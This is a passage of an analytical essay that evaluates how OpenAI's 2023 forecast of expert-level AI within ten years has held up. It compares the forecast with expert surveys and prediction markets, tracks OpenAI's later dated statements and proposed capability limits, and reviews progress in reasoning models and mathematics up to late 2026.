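# How OpenAI's 2023 forecast of superintelligence within ten years has held up

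## What OpenAI forecast in May 2023 and how to test it

On 22 May 2023 OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, published *Governance of superintelligence*, a short essay on how the world should govern AI far more capable than any that then existed. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three co-founders who led the company at the time, wrote it. The essay begins with a forecast that it was "conceivable that within the next ten years" AI would "exceed expert skill level in most domains" and do as much productive work as one of the largest companies of the day. The deadline is therefore 22 May 2033.

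Nearly everything after that sentence is about policy. OpenAI wanted the leading developers to coordinate, perhaps by agreeing on a yearly limit to the growth of AI capability. It also wanted an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to audit any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. It called for research on how to make such systems safe, and opposed requiring licences or audits for smaller models. The forecast was meant to explain why this work should start in 2023. People often prepare for things they think are merely possible, so the call to prepare doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI thought superintelligence was likely within ten years.

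OpenAI's best model in May 2023 was GPT-4, then about ten weeks old. The researcher Andy Matuschak wrote in his notes that it would do as well as a typical well-educated teenager on a short intellectual task, and often much better. He called it "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Altman and his co-authors judged the risks of such systems to be about as large as those of other internet technologies. By Matuschak's estimate, then, the forecast was of progress from a well-educated teenager's level on short tasks to an expert's level in most fields.

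### A hedge, a date and two conditions

OpenAI called superintelligence within ten years "conceivable" but gave no probability. The ten-year window is fixed at 3,653 days, of which 1,294, or about 35%, had passed by 6 December 2026.

The forecast has two conditions, one about expert skill (the skill condition) and one about corporate-scale work (the output condition). They are joined by "and", so both have to hold by the deadline. The skill condition concerns ability, so a system that beat most experts in a laboratory would meet it even if it never reached a customer. The output condition, on its plain reading, concerns work that AI actually does, so it also depends on prices, regulation, the supply of chips and customers' willingness to use AI. Because the forecast refers to "today's largest corporations", the comparison is with those companies at their 2023 size, however much they have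 grown since.

### Why this is not a forecast of superintelligence

The word "superintelligence" is in the title of the essay and all through the text, but not in the forecast sentence. OpenAI defined the term just above that sentence, as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI". For AGI the company has a definition in its charter, the statement of principles that it works under. There OpenAI describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". (Elsewhere the company has been looser: OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* has only "generally smarter than humans".)

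The forecast is similar to the charter's definition of AGI, since both compare AI with people across most of what people do for a living. The forecast is stricter in requiring expert skill and a certain amount of work, but less strict in not requiring the systems to be highly autonomous. AI that only just met both of the forecast's conditions in 2033 would be roughly an AGI in the charter's sense, and superintelligence, as OpenAI defined it, would be dramatically more capable than that.

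The stronger reading, that the ten years refer to superintelligence, has some support from the context, since OpenAI put the sentence between a definition of superintelligence and a paragraph on its dangers. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* (2023), the essayist Alberto Romero accused OpenAI of "intentional ambiguity" on this point. He wrote that an outsider might well take the ten years to refer to superintelligence, but that this was too soon even by optimists' standards and AGI by 2033 was the reasonable reading. He also complained that OpenAI had defined one vague term by means of another. Yet his own headline emphasized the date, saying that OpenAI says we have ten years to prepare. A forecast should be judged by its wording, and Romero's reading fits OpenAI's wording best.

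Press coverage split the same way. CBS News' *AI could be smarter than "experts" in 10 years, OpenAI CEO says* reported the skill condition and kept the "could", but left out the output condition. DailyAI's *OpenAI CEO frames regulation for superintelligent AIs* (2023) treated superintelligence as another name for AGI and reported that the three men thought it achievable within ten years. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* noted that they had not defined the term any further. Brockman distinguished superintelligence from AGI at an investors' conference that same week, where he wanted people to think about "not just general intelligence, but what we call super intelligence", according to Goldman Sachs' *OpenAI co-founder says international cooperation is needed as we move toward 'superintelligence'* (2023).

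"Superintelligence within ten years" is therefore a stronger claim than the one OpenAI made in May. (The company did say six weeks later, in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), that superintelligence could arrive this decade, but that is a separate forecast with an earlier date.)

### What a scorer has to settle

Forecasts about AI are hard to grade even when the milestones are narrow. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* went through 32 specific milestones from an older survey of AI researchers and found it "hard and subjective" to say when AI had first reached each one. OpenAI's phrase "most domains" is much vaguer than any of those milestones.

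The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts and practised forecasters, gives a careful definition of AGI in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The system must be sold commercially and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every occupation that is not mainly physical. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever did not specify such criteria, so anyone scoring their forecast has to choose some.

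The choice of domains probably matters most. If a scorer lists 100 occupations and 40 of them are mainly physical, like wiring a house or performing surgery, AI without capable robots would have to beat the experts in 51 of the other 60, or 85% of them, to reach a majority. If the scorer leaves out the physical occupations, 31 of 60 is enough. These numbers are invented to illustrate the effect. The essay doesn't exclude physical work. "Domains" could also mean academic subjects or kinds of task instead of occupations, and AI may do well on one list and badly on another. "Most" is easier to interpret, because in ordinary English it means more than half, which is a much weaker requirement than the institute's "every".

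The test also depends on which experts AI is compared with, because AI that outperforms the typical tax lawyer may still do worse than the best one for years. "Expert skill level" seems to mean the level that makes somebody an expert, so the natural comparison is with a competent working professional. Requiring AI to beat the best person alive in each field would go beyond the text.

OpenAI's forecast refers to "AI systems" in the plural, so no single model has to do everything. A medical system and a separate programming system can each count in its own domain. The skill condition is therefore easier to meet than many definitions of AGI.

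How much human help to allow is the hardest of these choices, because the sentence doesn't mention it. A person may pick the problem, supply the files, notice that the answer is wrong and ask again, and at some point the skill is no longer the machine's. For the skill condition, it seems fair to let people set the task and accept the result, but not do any of the expert work. For the output condition, it is less clear how to divide credit for what a person and an AI produce together, and the answer can change the total by a large factor.

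### How much the hedge is worth

Forecasters commonly grade a probability with the Brier score. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

Scoring the forecast requires assigning a probability to "conceivable." If the word means 20% and both conditions hold by May 2033, the score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, which is poor. If they do not hold, the score is (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, which is very good. If the word means 50%, the score is 0.25 either way. The score therefore depends on how the word is read, and it may not match how the forecast is remembered. A success in 2033 would make OpenAI look farsighted even though the 20% reading would score poorly.

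If the real chance of the event is p, a stated 20% scores 0.04 + 0.6p on average and a stated 50% always scores 0.25. Lower scores are better, so the cautious reading would serve a forecaster better if p is below 0.35, and the bolder reading would if p is higher. A single outcome can't show what p was, but other people's opinions at the time give some idea of whether OpenAI was being bold.

### What other forecasters expected

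A few months after the essay, Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran the largest survey of the time, with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the respondents' forecasts, including one for "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A straight line between those two points gives about 22% by 2033, a crude estimate but close to the 20% reading of "conceivable".

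That event is harder to achieve than OpenAI's skill condition because it covers every task and adds a cost requirement. The researchers should therefore have given the skill condition alone a probability somewhat higher than 22%.

But the same researchers gave much later dates when asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. They put the 10% mark at 2037 and the 50% mark at 2116, which implies a chance of less than 10% by 2033. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of about 70 years but suspected the wording. Wording also affected the 50% point for high-level machine intelligence, which was 17 years away when people named a year for a fixed probability and 34 years away when they named a probability for a fixed year. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the weaknesses of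 expert surveys, and adds that optimists about the field may be over-represented. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues partly address the concern about optimists in the journal version of their paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, where they report that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates.

The survey is more helpful on superintelligence. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions two years and thirty years after high-level machine intelligence. The median answers were 10% and 60%. By those estimates, superintelligence by 2033 was unlikely, and far less likely than what OpenAI's leaders had called conceivable.

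Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions, was much closer to OpenAI. Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, noted on 24 March 2023 that the site expected the first general AI system in about ten years, almost exactly the deadline OpenAI set two months later. To count, one system must do everything on a list. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another site, describes "a single unified software system" that can, among other things, pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to unmask it through text, images and audio. As a commenter on Leong's post pointed out, none of this requires AI to automate labour or scientific research. The Metaculus date therefore has some bearing on the skill condition but almost none on the output condition.

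A commenter called titotal doubted those numbers and, in a reply to Leong, predicted a bubble like the dot-com boom and no AGI within ten years. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, looked up the site's record on AI questions and found that the community's forecasts a year before the answer was known had an average Brier score of 0.254, slightly worse than saying 50% every time. That average covers only 13 questions, so the evidence is weak, but it is a reason not to rely on the site's dates.

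By 2026 the Metaculus date for the first general AI system had moved closer, though unevenly. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives the February 2026 forecast as a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033. By the middle of the year the median was November 2030. The date for Metaculus's easier question, about "weakly general" AI, moved later. That question involves exam mathematics, a simpler Turing test and the old video game Montezuma's Revenge. In 2023 the predicted date was January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026*, and the median is now September 2027. Metaculus users also expect 28 months between weak AGI and the first superintelligence. Counted from September 2027, that would put superintelligence in January 2030, ten months *before* the first general AI system. Medians from different questions don't strictly add up,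 and different people answered each question, but it seems unlikely that many of them hold all three views at once.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which answered in April and May 2026, is far more cautious. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that AGI exists by the institute's demanding definition. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, who are experienced forecasters with strong records, gave 2047. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, so the chance by 2033 is lower. Part of the gap with Metaculus must come from the institute's definition, which covers every non-physical occupation, whereas OpenAI's leaders specified only most domains. The panel's figure is therefore best treated as a lower bound on the chance that the skill condition is met.

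That minimum may be too low. In the same round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task, measured in the working time of a human expert, AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Forecasts for mathematics were further off. The researchers surveyed in 2023 had expected AI to take 27 years to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous open questions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that a similar survey in December 2024 put the date at about 2054, and that AI seems to have solved one of the problems in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Of the groups whose forecasts Todd compared over 18 months, superforecasters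 and the general public underestimated progress the most. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly.

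## How OpenAI's dates and wording changed after 2023

After May 2023, OpenAI's leaders kept making forecasts, mostly about AGI or superintelligence and rarely about expert skill or corporate output. Some of the new dates fall years before May 2033, and others could fall after it. In his latest interview, Altman gave no date.

### Superintelligence "this decade"

On 5 July 2023, six weeks after the forecast, OpenAI announced a research team called Superalignment to work on getting AI that is much smarter than people to follow human intent. OpenAI wrote that superintelligence "seems far off now" but "could arrive this decade". If the decade ends with 2029, that is almost three and a half years earlier than the May 2033 deadline. The claim is also bigger, since OpenAI explained in a footnote that it had chosen "superintelligence" over "AGI" to stress "a much higher capability level".

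The two statements don't conflict, because "could" is about as weak as "conceivable". Superintelligence would presumably exceed expert skill in most domains, so anyone who gives it a 10% chance by the end of 2029 must give the skill condition at least a 10% chance of being met by May 2033. This doesn't hold for the output condition, which also depends on adoption.

OpenAI also set itself a four-year goal for safety research, separate from its forecast of when superintelligence would arrive. It wanted to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to have that system work on controlling superintelligence. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, gave the end date as mid-2027 in episode *24* of AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research. OpenAI promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, a fixed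 amount that would have become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips.

OpenAI broke up the team after about ten months, when Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). Half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised computing power. This suggests that OpenAI's leaders either didn't think they had to plan around 2029 or found other things more urgent, but it doesn't make superintelligence by that date more or less likely.

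### "A few thousand days"

The next date came from Altman alone. Altman (2024) wrote in *The Intelligence Age*, a 23 September essay on his personal blog, that superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand days (!)" but might take longer.

Counting from that day, 2,000 days end in March 2030, 3,000 in December 2032, 4,000 in September 2035 and 5,000 in June 2038. The May 2033 deadline comes after about 3,160 days. "A few" normally means at least three, so Altman's range most naturally starts five months before the deadline and extends well beyond it. Even 2,000 days would end more than two months after "this decade" does.

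Altman's date was therefore later than the one OpenAI had given fourteen months before, but reporters took it to mean that superintelligence was coming soon. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, wrote that AI could become smarter than humans sooner than many people expect. Altman's choice to count in days may have contributed to this reading, since 3,000 days sounds sooner than eight years.

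### Nearer dates for smaller claims

In his January 2025 blog post *Reflections*, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", a line that Pillay (2025) reported for TIME. He also wrote that the company was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence, but he gave no date for either. He dated only an early, modest version of the output condition. He thought that in 2025 the first AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step) might "join the workforce" and materially change the output of companies.

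In his June 2025 post *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman sounded surer about superintelligence, saying humanity was "close to building" it, but he gave no date. He again dated only smaller advances, and he hedged more the further off they were. He wrote that agents that do real cognitive work had already arrived in 2025, that systems that can "figure out novel insights" would "likely" arrive in 2026, and that robots able to do tasks in the real world "may" arrive in 2027.

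Altman predicted that one person would get much more done in 2030 than in 2020. He thought experts who adopted the new tools would probably still be much better than novices. These predictions about people working with AI are compatible with the skill condition, because an expert could be better than a novice even when AI is better than both, but they are modest for somebody who expects superintelligence soon. The post is bolder about research. Altman called the use of AI to speed up AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. He wrote that progress would obviously be very different if AI could do a decade's research in a year or a month.

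In October 2025, a few months later, OpenAI set dates for that idea. *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028* lists two internal goals presented by Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. By September 2026 OpenAI wanted an AI system at the level of a research intern that could significantly speed up its researchers. By March 2028 it wanted a fully automated AI researcher that could complete large research projects on its own. The second date is more than five years before May 2033. It is also about eight months after the Superalignment team's deadline, although that team's plan had depended on an automated researcher of roughly human level.

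A company can set a goal that it expects to miss, so these two dates are weaker evidence of what OpenAI believed than a forecast would be, but they are much easier to check. An automated AI researcher would exceed expert skill in only one domain or a few related ones, but it could speed up progress in the others.

In the same presentation, Pachocki said that superintelligence was "possibly less than a decade away", meaning systems smarter than humans in many key areas. That is close to the skill condition and far below OpenAI's 2023 definition. Ten years from October 2025 is October 2035, more than two years after the deadline set in 2023. The predicted wait was about ten years in May 2023 and up to ten in October 2025, for something not obviously harder, so it had hardly shrunk in two and a half years. However, "less than a decade" could also mean three or five years, and Pachocki may have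 had a shorter period like that in mind.

### Altman's statements in 2026

In 2026 Altman spoke more firmly about AGI but more vaguely about what would come after it. On 26 July he told an interviewer that humanity was already in the singularity, the period when AI progress becomes too fast for people to follow. According to a Chinese summary by 茄子 (2026), *奥尔特曼最新访谈*, he described it as a continuing exponential curve with no single starting moment. Without such a moment, the start of the singularity is hard to date, and his claim that it has begun is even harder to disprove.

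Altman's other comments on the output condition were mostly cautious. In the July interview he named chips and electricity as the main physical bottlenecks and admitted that OpenAI had badly underestimated how much computing power it would need. In another interview, on 23 August, he said that at the time of GPT-4 he had expected AI to disrupt the software industry quickly, but three years later he thought he had underestimated the inertia of people and the economy, according to the Chinese account in 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026). He gave himself as an example, saying that he has Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but still opens emails, copies and pastes, and keeps to-do lists as he did twenty years ago.

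GPT-4 was still new when Altman signed the May 2023 forecast, so the forecast roughly described what he believed at the time. One of the three men behind it now thinks he was too optimistic about adoption, but he has not said the same about the models' skill.

Three days later, TIME published *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026), in which Altman said the company was "not quite yet" at AGI but would have an internal system that he would call AGI by the end of the year. This is the firmest of his dated statements and sets the earliest deadline for AGI, more than six years before May 2033. A system that fitted the charter's definition of AGI would come close to meeting the skill condition. But Altman himself would judge whether the system was AGI, and outsiders might not be able to check because it would be internal.

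OpenAI was already using the term "AGI" more freely by September. It announced the beginning of the "AGI Era" when it launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). An "AGI Era" can begin before AGI exists, so the slogan is compatible with Altman's "not quite yet".

By December Altman had become less willing to predict. On a podcast by the investment firm a16z, released on 6 December, he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" but that he couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029 (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). A fuller Chinese version, 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), includes his reasoning. He said that in 2000 people could predict 2020 fairly accurately, and that in 2020 they could still roughly foresee 2025. He also said that a year earlier he would have insisted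 no machine could prove an encryption scheme unbreakable, but that after using OpenAI's newest internal models he was agnostic about all such questions.

If Altman can't say what 2029 will be like, he can't say much about 2033 either. But his uncertainty seems to be mostly about how far AI will exceed his expectations. He gave examples of AI doing things he had thought impossible, and none of the models disappointing him. He was therefore more confident about AI's abilities in the interview than OpenAI was in its 2023 forecast, though he gave no date.

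He also expects AI to push prices down so far that GDP, the money value of what an economy produces, may fall while people live much better. If he is right, testing the output condition by comparing AI's revenue with a large company's would understate how much work AI does.

### Limits on superintelligence

A week before the podcast, on 30 November, Altman and Brockman had proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they still called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but said they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that takes control of the future away from people. In early September, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) had already described the company as looking for someone to slow everybody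 down. That month, Altman also asked the UN Security Council for shared standards, and OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models over a safety problem.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the proposal's two principles. The first is that the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is that a company would have to show it has enough safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI wants to measure capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and thinks the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman didn't say where that threshold should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

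The yearly limit on capability growth that OpenAI suggested in May 2023 would not depend on progress in safety research. Suppose experts score 100 on some scale of skill and the best AI scores 80 (the numbers are invented). If developers allow four points of growth a year, AI matches the experts after five years. Under the 2026 proposal, by contrast, AI could reach the first threshold within months but would then have to stay there until somebody showed that the safeguards were good enough, which might take a year or never happen.

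The 2023 idea would delay the forecast by a fairly predictable amount, while the effect of the 2026 proposal depends on where the thresholds are set. A first threshold far above human level would still let models meet the skill condition, but one near or below expert level could prevent them from meeting it. The effect is hard to predict because the proposal uses perplexity, a single score for text prediction that doesn't show in which fields a model is better than people.

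Limits of this kind might affect the output condition less, because they restrict how capable a system is but not how many copies of it a company runs. In the December interview, Altman described groups of ten thousand agents working on one problem without a leader as an additional way of scaling AI. Enough agents below the threshold could perhaps do a large corporation's work, but somebody would still have to monitor them, which costs more as their number grows.

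The hardest case is recursive self-improvement (RSI). In the interview Altman said he was not very confident that nothing would go wrong for people if "we push the button on full RSI", and that there should be limits on how fast and how far it goes. But OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is an automated AI researcher, a large part of what RSI requires. If the company takes the limits seriously, it may have to postpone that goal or restrict what the system can work on, which would make the early dates for superintelligence less likely.

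If such limits hold AI below expert level until May 2033, the forecast will have failed, since OpenAI made no exception in it for policy. That failure would not be evidence that OpenAI had overestimated how fast the technology could advance. The essay that opened with the forecast also called for coordination between developers, which could itself make the forecast fail if adopted.

### The objection that the dates serve fundraising

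Critics say OpenAI gives these dates because it needs enormous amounts of money, and investors pay more for a product that will soon change the world. TechSpot pointed out that OpenAI was trying to raise $6 billion to $6.5 billion when Altman wrote of "a few thousand days". Two years later, 钛媒体's Chinese article *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* linked the claim that OpenAI will reach AGI by the end of 2026 to a contest over capital. It also reported that an OpenAI executive put the company 80% of the way to AGI, but the figure means little because nobody has defined the remaining 20%.

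The wording has also changed in convenient ways, and the terms are so loosely defined that Altman can announce success more or less when he likes. In June 2025 he wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started. By July 2026 he was saying that humanity was in the singularity, but that December he said it was "on the eve" of the singularity, which moved the event back into the future. In January 2025 OpenAI claimed to know how to build AGI. Later that year Altman called AGI "not a super-useful term", and in August 2026 he promised it by December.

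Altman's own answer, in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), is that safety, not business pressure, must decide how fast OpenAI moves. Any chief executive would say that, so a better reply is that OpenAI has also done and said things that look bad for business. It says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Altman said publicly that customers had taken up AI more slowly than he expected, and he now argues for limits on the product his investors are paying for.

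That reply is good but incomplete. Shared limits would also hold back OpenAI's rivals, and a warning that a product may become too powerful is a kind of advertisement for it. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, found the warning comical because Altman heads one of the biggest AI companies and could do something about it himself. OpenAI probably has mixed motives. But a motive to exaggerate doesn't make a date wrong, and in Todd's comparison the company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic.

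The complaint about shifting terms is more serious, because a forecast can't be proven wrong if its meaning keeps changing. It applies least to the May 2023 forecast. The phrase "most domains" is vague, but it is on record, and nothing Altman has since said about AGI or the singularity changes it.

The table lists the statements in order, starting with the forecast. If a statement gives only a year, the deadline is the end of that year.

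| Statement | Date | Claim | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on governance | 22 May 2023 | "Conceivable" that AI exceeds expert skill in most domains and does a large corporation's work | 22 May 2033 |
| OpenAI on Superalignment | 5 July 2023 | Superintelligence "could arrive this decade" | End of 2029 |
| Altman in *The Intelligence Age* | 23 September 2024 | Superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" | March 2030 (2,000 days) to June 2038 (5,000 days) |
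| Altman in *Reflections* | January 2025 | First AI agents may "join the workforce" | End of 2025 |
| Altman in *The Gentle Singularity* | June 2025 | Novel insights likely, then perhaps robots doing real-world tasks | End of 2026, end of 2027 |
| Pachocki's research goals | October 2025 | AI research intern, then automated AI researcher | September 2026, March 2028 |
| Pachocki on superintelligence | October 2025 | "Possibly less than a decade away" | October 2035 |
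| Altman to Heath | August 2026 | An internal system that he would call AGI | End of 2026 |
| Altman and Brockman on limits | 30 November 2026 | Superintelligence only within agreed limits | None |
| Altman on the a16z podcast | 6 December 2026 | "On the eve of the singularity" | None |

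## Whether AI exceeds expert skill in most domains

By December 2026 AI was better than experts in some fields, most clearly mathematics and theoretical computer science. It was close to them in much desk work and well behind in most physical work. Most of the progress since GPT-4 came from better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and from much more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and training rewards the attempts that succeed.

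### Better prediction

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the usual measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does the same for every token in a long text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

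L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. L is the log-perplexity, and a lower value means better prediction.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, gives the loss (L) of OpenAI's models on some of the company's own code, which it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The typical probability a model gives the right token is e^(−L), or 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model at 0.76.

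That looks like a small gain for such a large change in what the models can do. Pachocki explains it by saying that prediction is the source of a model's intelligence and that most other methods only make use of it. According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, he also says that nobody knows how low the figure can go and that small improvements may matter more near the limit. But the scale is a poor guide to what comes next. The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

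Progress was also uneven. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the newer rate, OpenAI's best internal model would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it has little test data.

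GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 but predicted text only slightly better, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years must therefore have come from later stages of training.

### How reasoning models work

OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Companies train such models roughly as follows:

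1. They start with a pretrained model that can already write out its working.
2. They give it a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a calculation or a program that has to pass certain tests.
3. The model makes many attempts, each a long series of written steps that ends in an answer.
4. A checker marks each answer right or wrong, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely.
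5. After a great many problems, the model has learned habits that lead to right answers, like checking its own work or dropping an approach that isn't working.

The model can then use more computation on a question by writing more steps before it answers. OpenAI found that each tenfold increase in computation raised o1's accuracy by roughly the same number of points. The extra steps also make the model slower. ARC Prize, which runs a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI, needed 70 hours to test o1 on 400 of them, compared with 30 minutes for the older GPT-4o.

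The early version of o1 solved 21.2% of the puzzles, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. The gain was larger in Blocksworld, a planning test about stacking blocks. *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* reports a rise from 57.6% for the best earlier model to 97.8%. On a version that disguises the wording so that memorized plans are useless, the score rose from 4.3% to 52.8%. The researchers who ran the planning tests had been sceptical of language models, so they had little reason to exaggerate o1's results.

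OpenAI announced a stronger model, o3, in December 2024. In August 2025 it built reasoning into its default product, and its *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a system that automatically selects when to use longer reasoning.

Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, used these models to separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, set OpenAI's log-perplexity beside Anthropic's capability index, which combines many tests into one score. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the figures:

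| Model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

Log-perplexity alone would be a bad way to judge whether AI meets the skill condition. GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but their scores differ by 15.5 points. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

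Anthropic's index relies mostly on private tests, according to the notes in *Epoch AI*, but the gap doesn't depend on them. Anthropic adapted its index from one published by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's index uses a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025), which places models and tests on one scale, so a model gets more credit for passing harder tests. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-4o scores 128, o1 142 and o3 147. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before.

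Training on checkable answers probably made progress uneven. Computers can check a proof or a program in seconds, but they can't easily check whether a legal strategy was wise.

### Mathematics and computer science

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that Epoch AI uses to test AI. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, according to henry (2026) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. The problems come from many branches of mathematics, so probably few mathematicians could match that score alone.

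Epoch AI has since turned to unsolved problems. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a test of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. An AI system must prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget.

AI is easy to compare with human experts on open problems, because every expert who tried to solve them failed. In November 2026, mathematicians using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

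A result in theoretical computer science is almost as striking, and it shows more clearly how little people contributed. The 3-SAT problem is to determine whether some choice of true and false for n variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, any method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a method whose number of steps has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, and supplied a computer-checked proof. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that researchers found simpler proofs within days. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model had found the core of such a method on 16 October with no human input.

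These results also confirm Altman's June 2025 prediction that systems able to "figure out novel insights" would likely arrive in 2026. Reports of such insights had been accumulating since the launch of GPT-6 Astra, which solved five open mathematical problems in a day, according to 快科技's *OpenAI史上最强！GPT-6一天攻破5道至今未解数学难题* (2026). Experts had worked on 3-SAT for decades without finding this combination of ideas, so the result is novel even if AI only recombines known ideas, as most mathematicians do. The prediction was modest, though, because Altman didn't say how many insights there would be or in which fields. The clearest examples are in fields where a computer can check the answer.

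Solving a problem is also only part of a researcher's job. Pachocki told MIT Technology Review that models help researchers turn ideas into working results but don't yet drive a research programme, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

### Software

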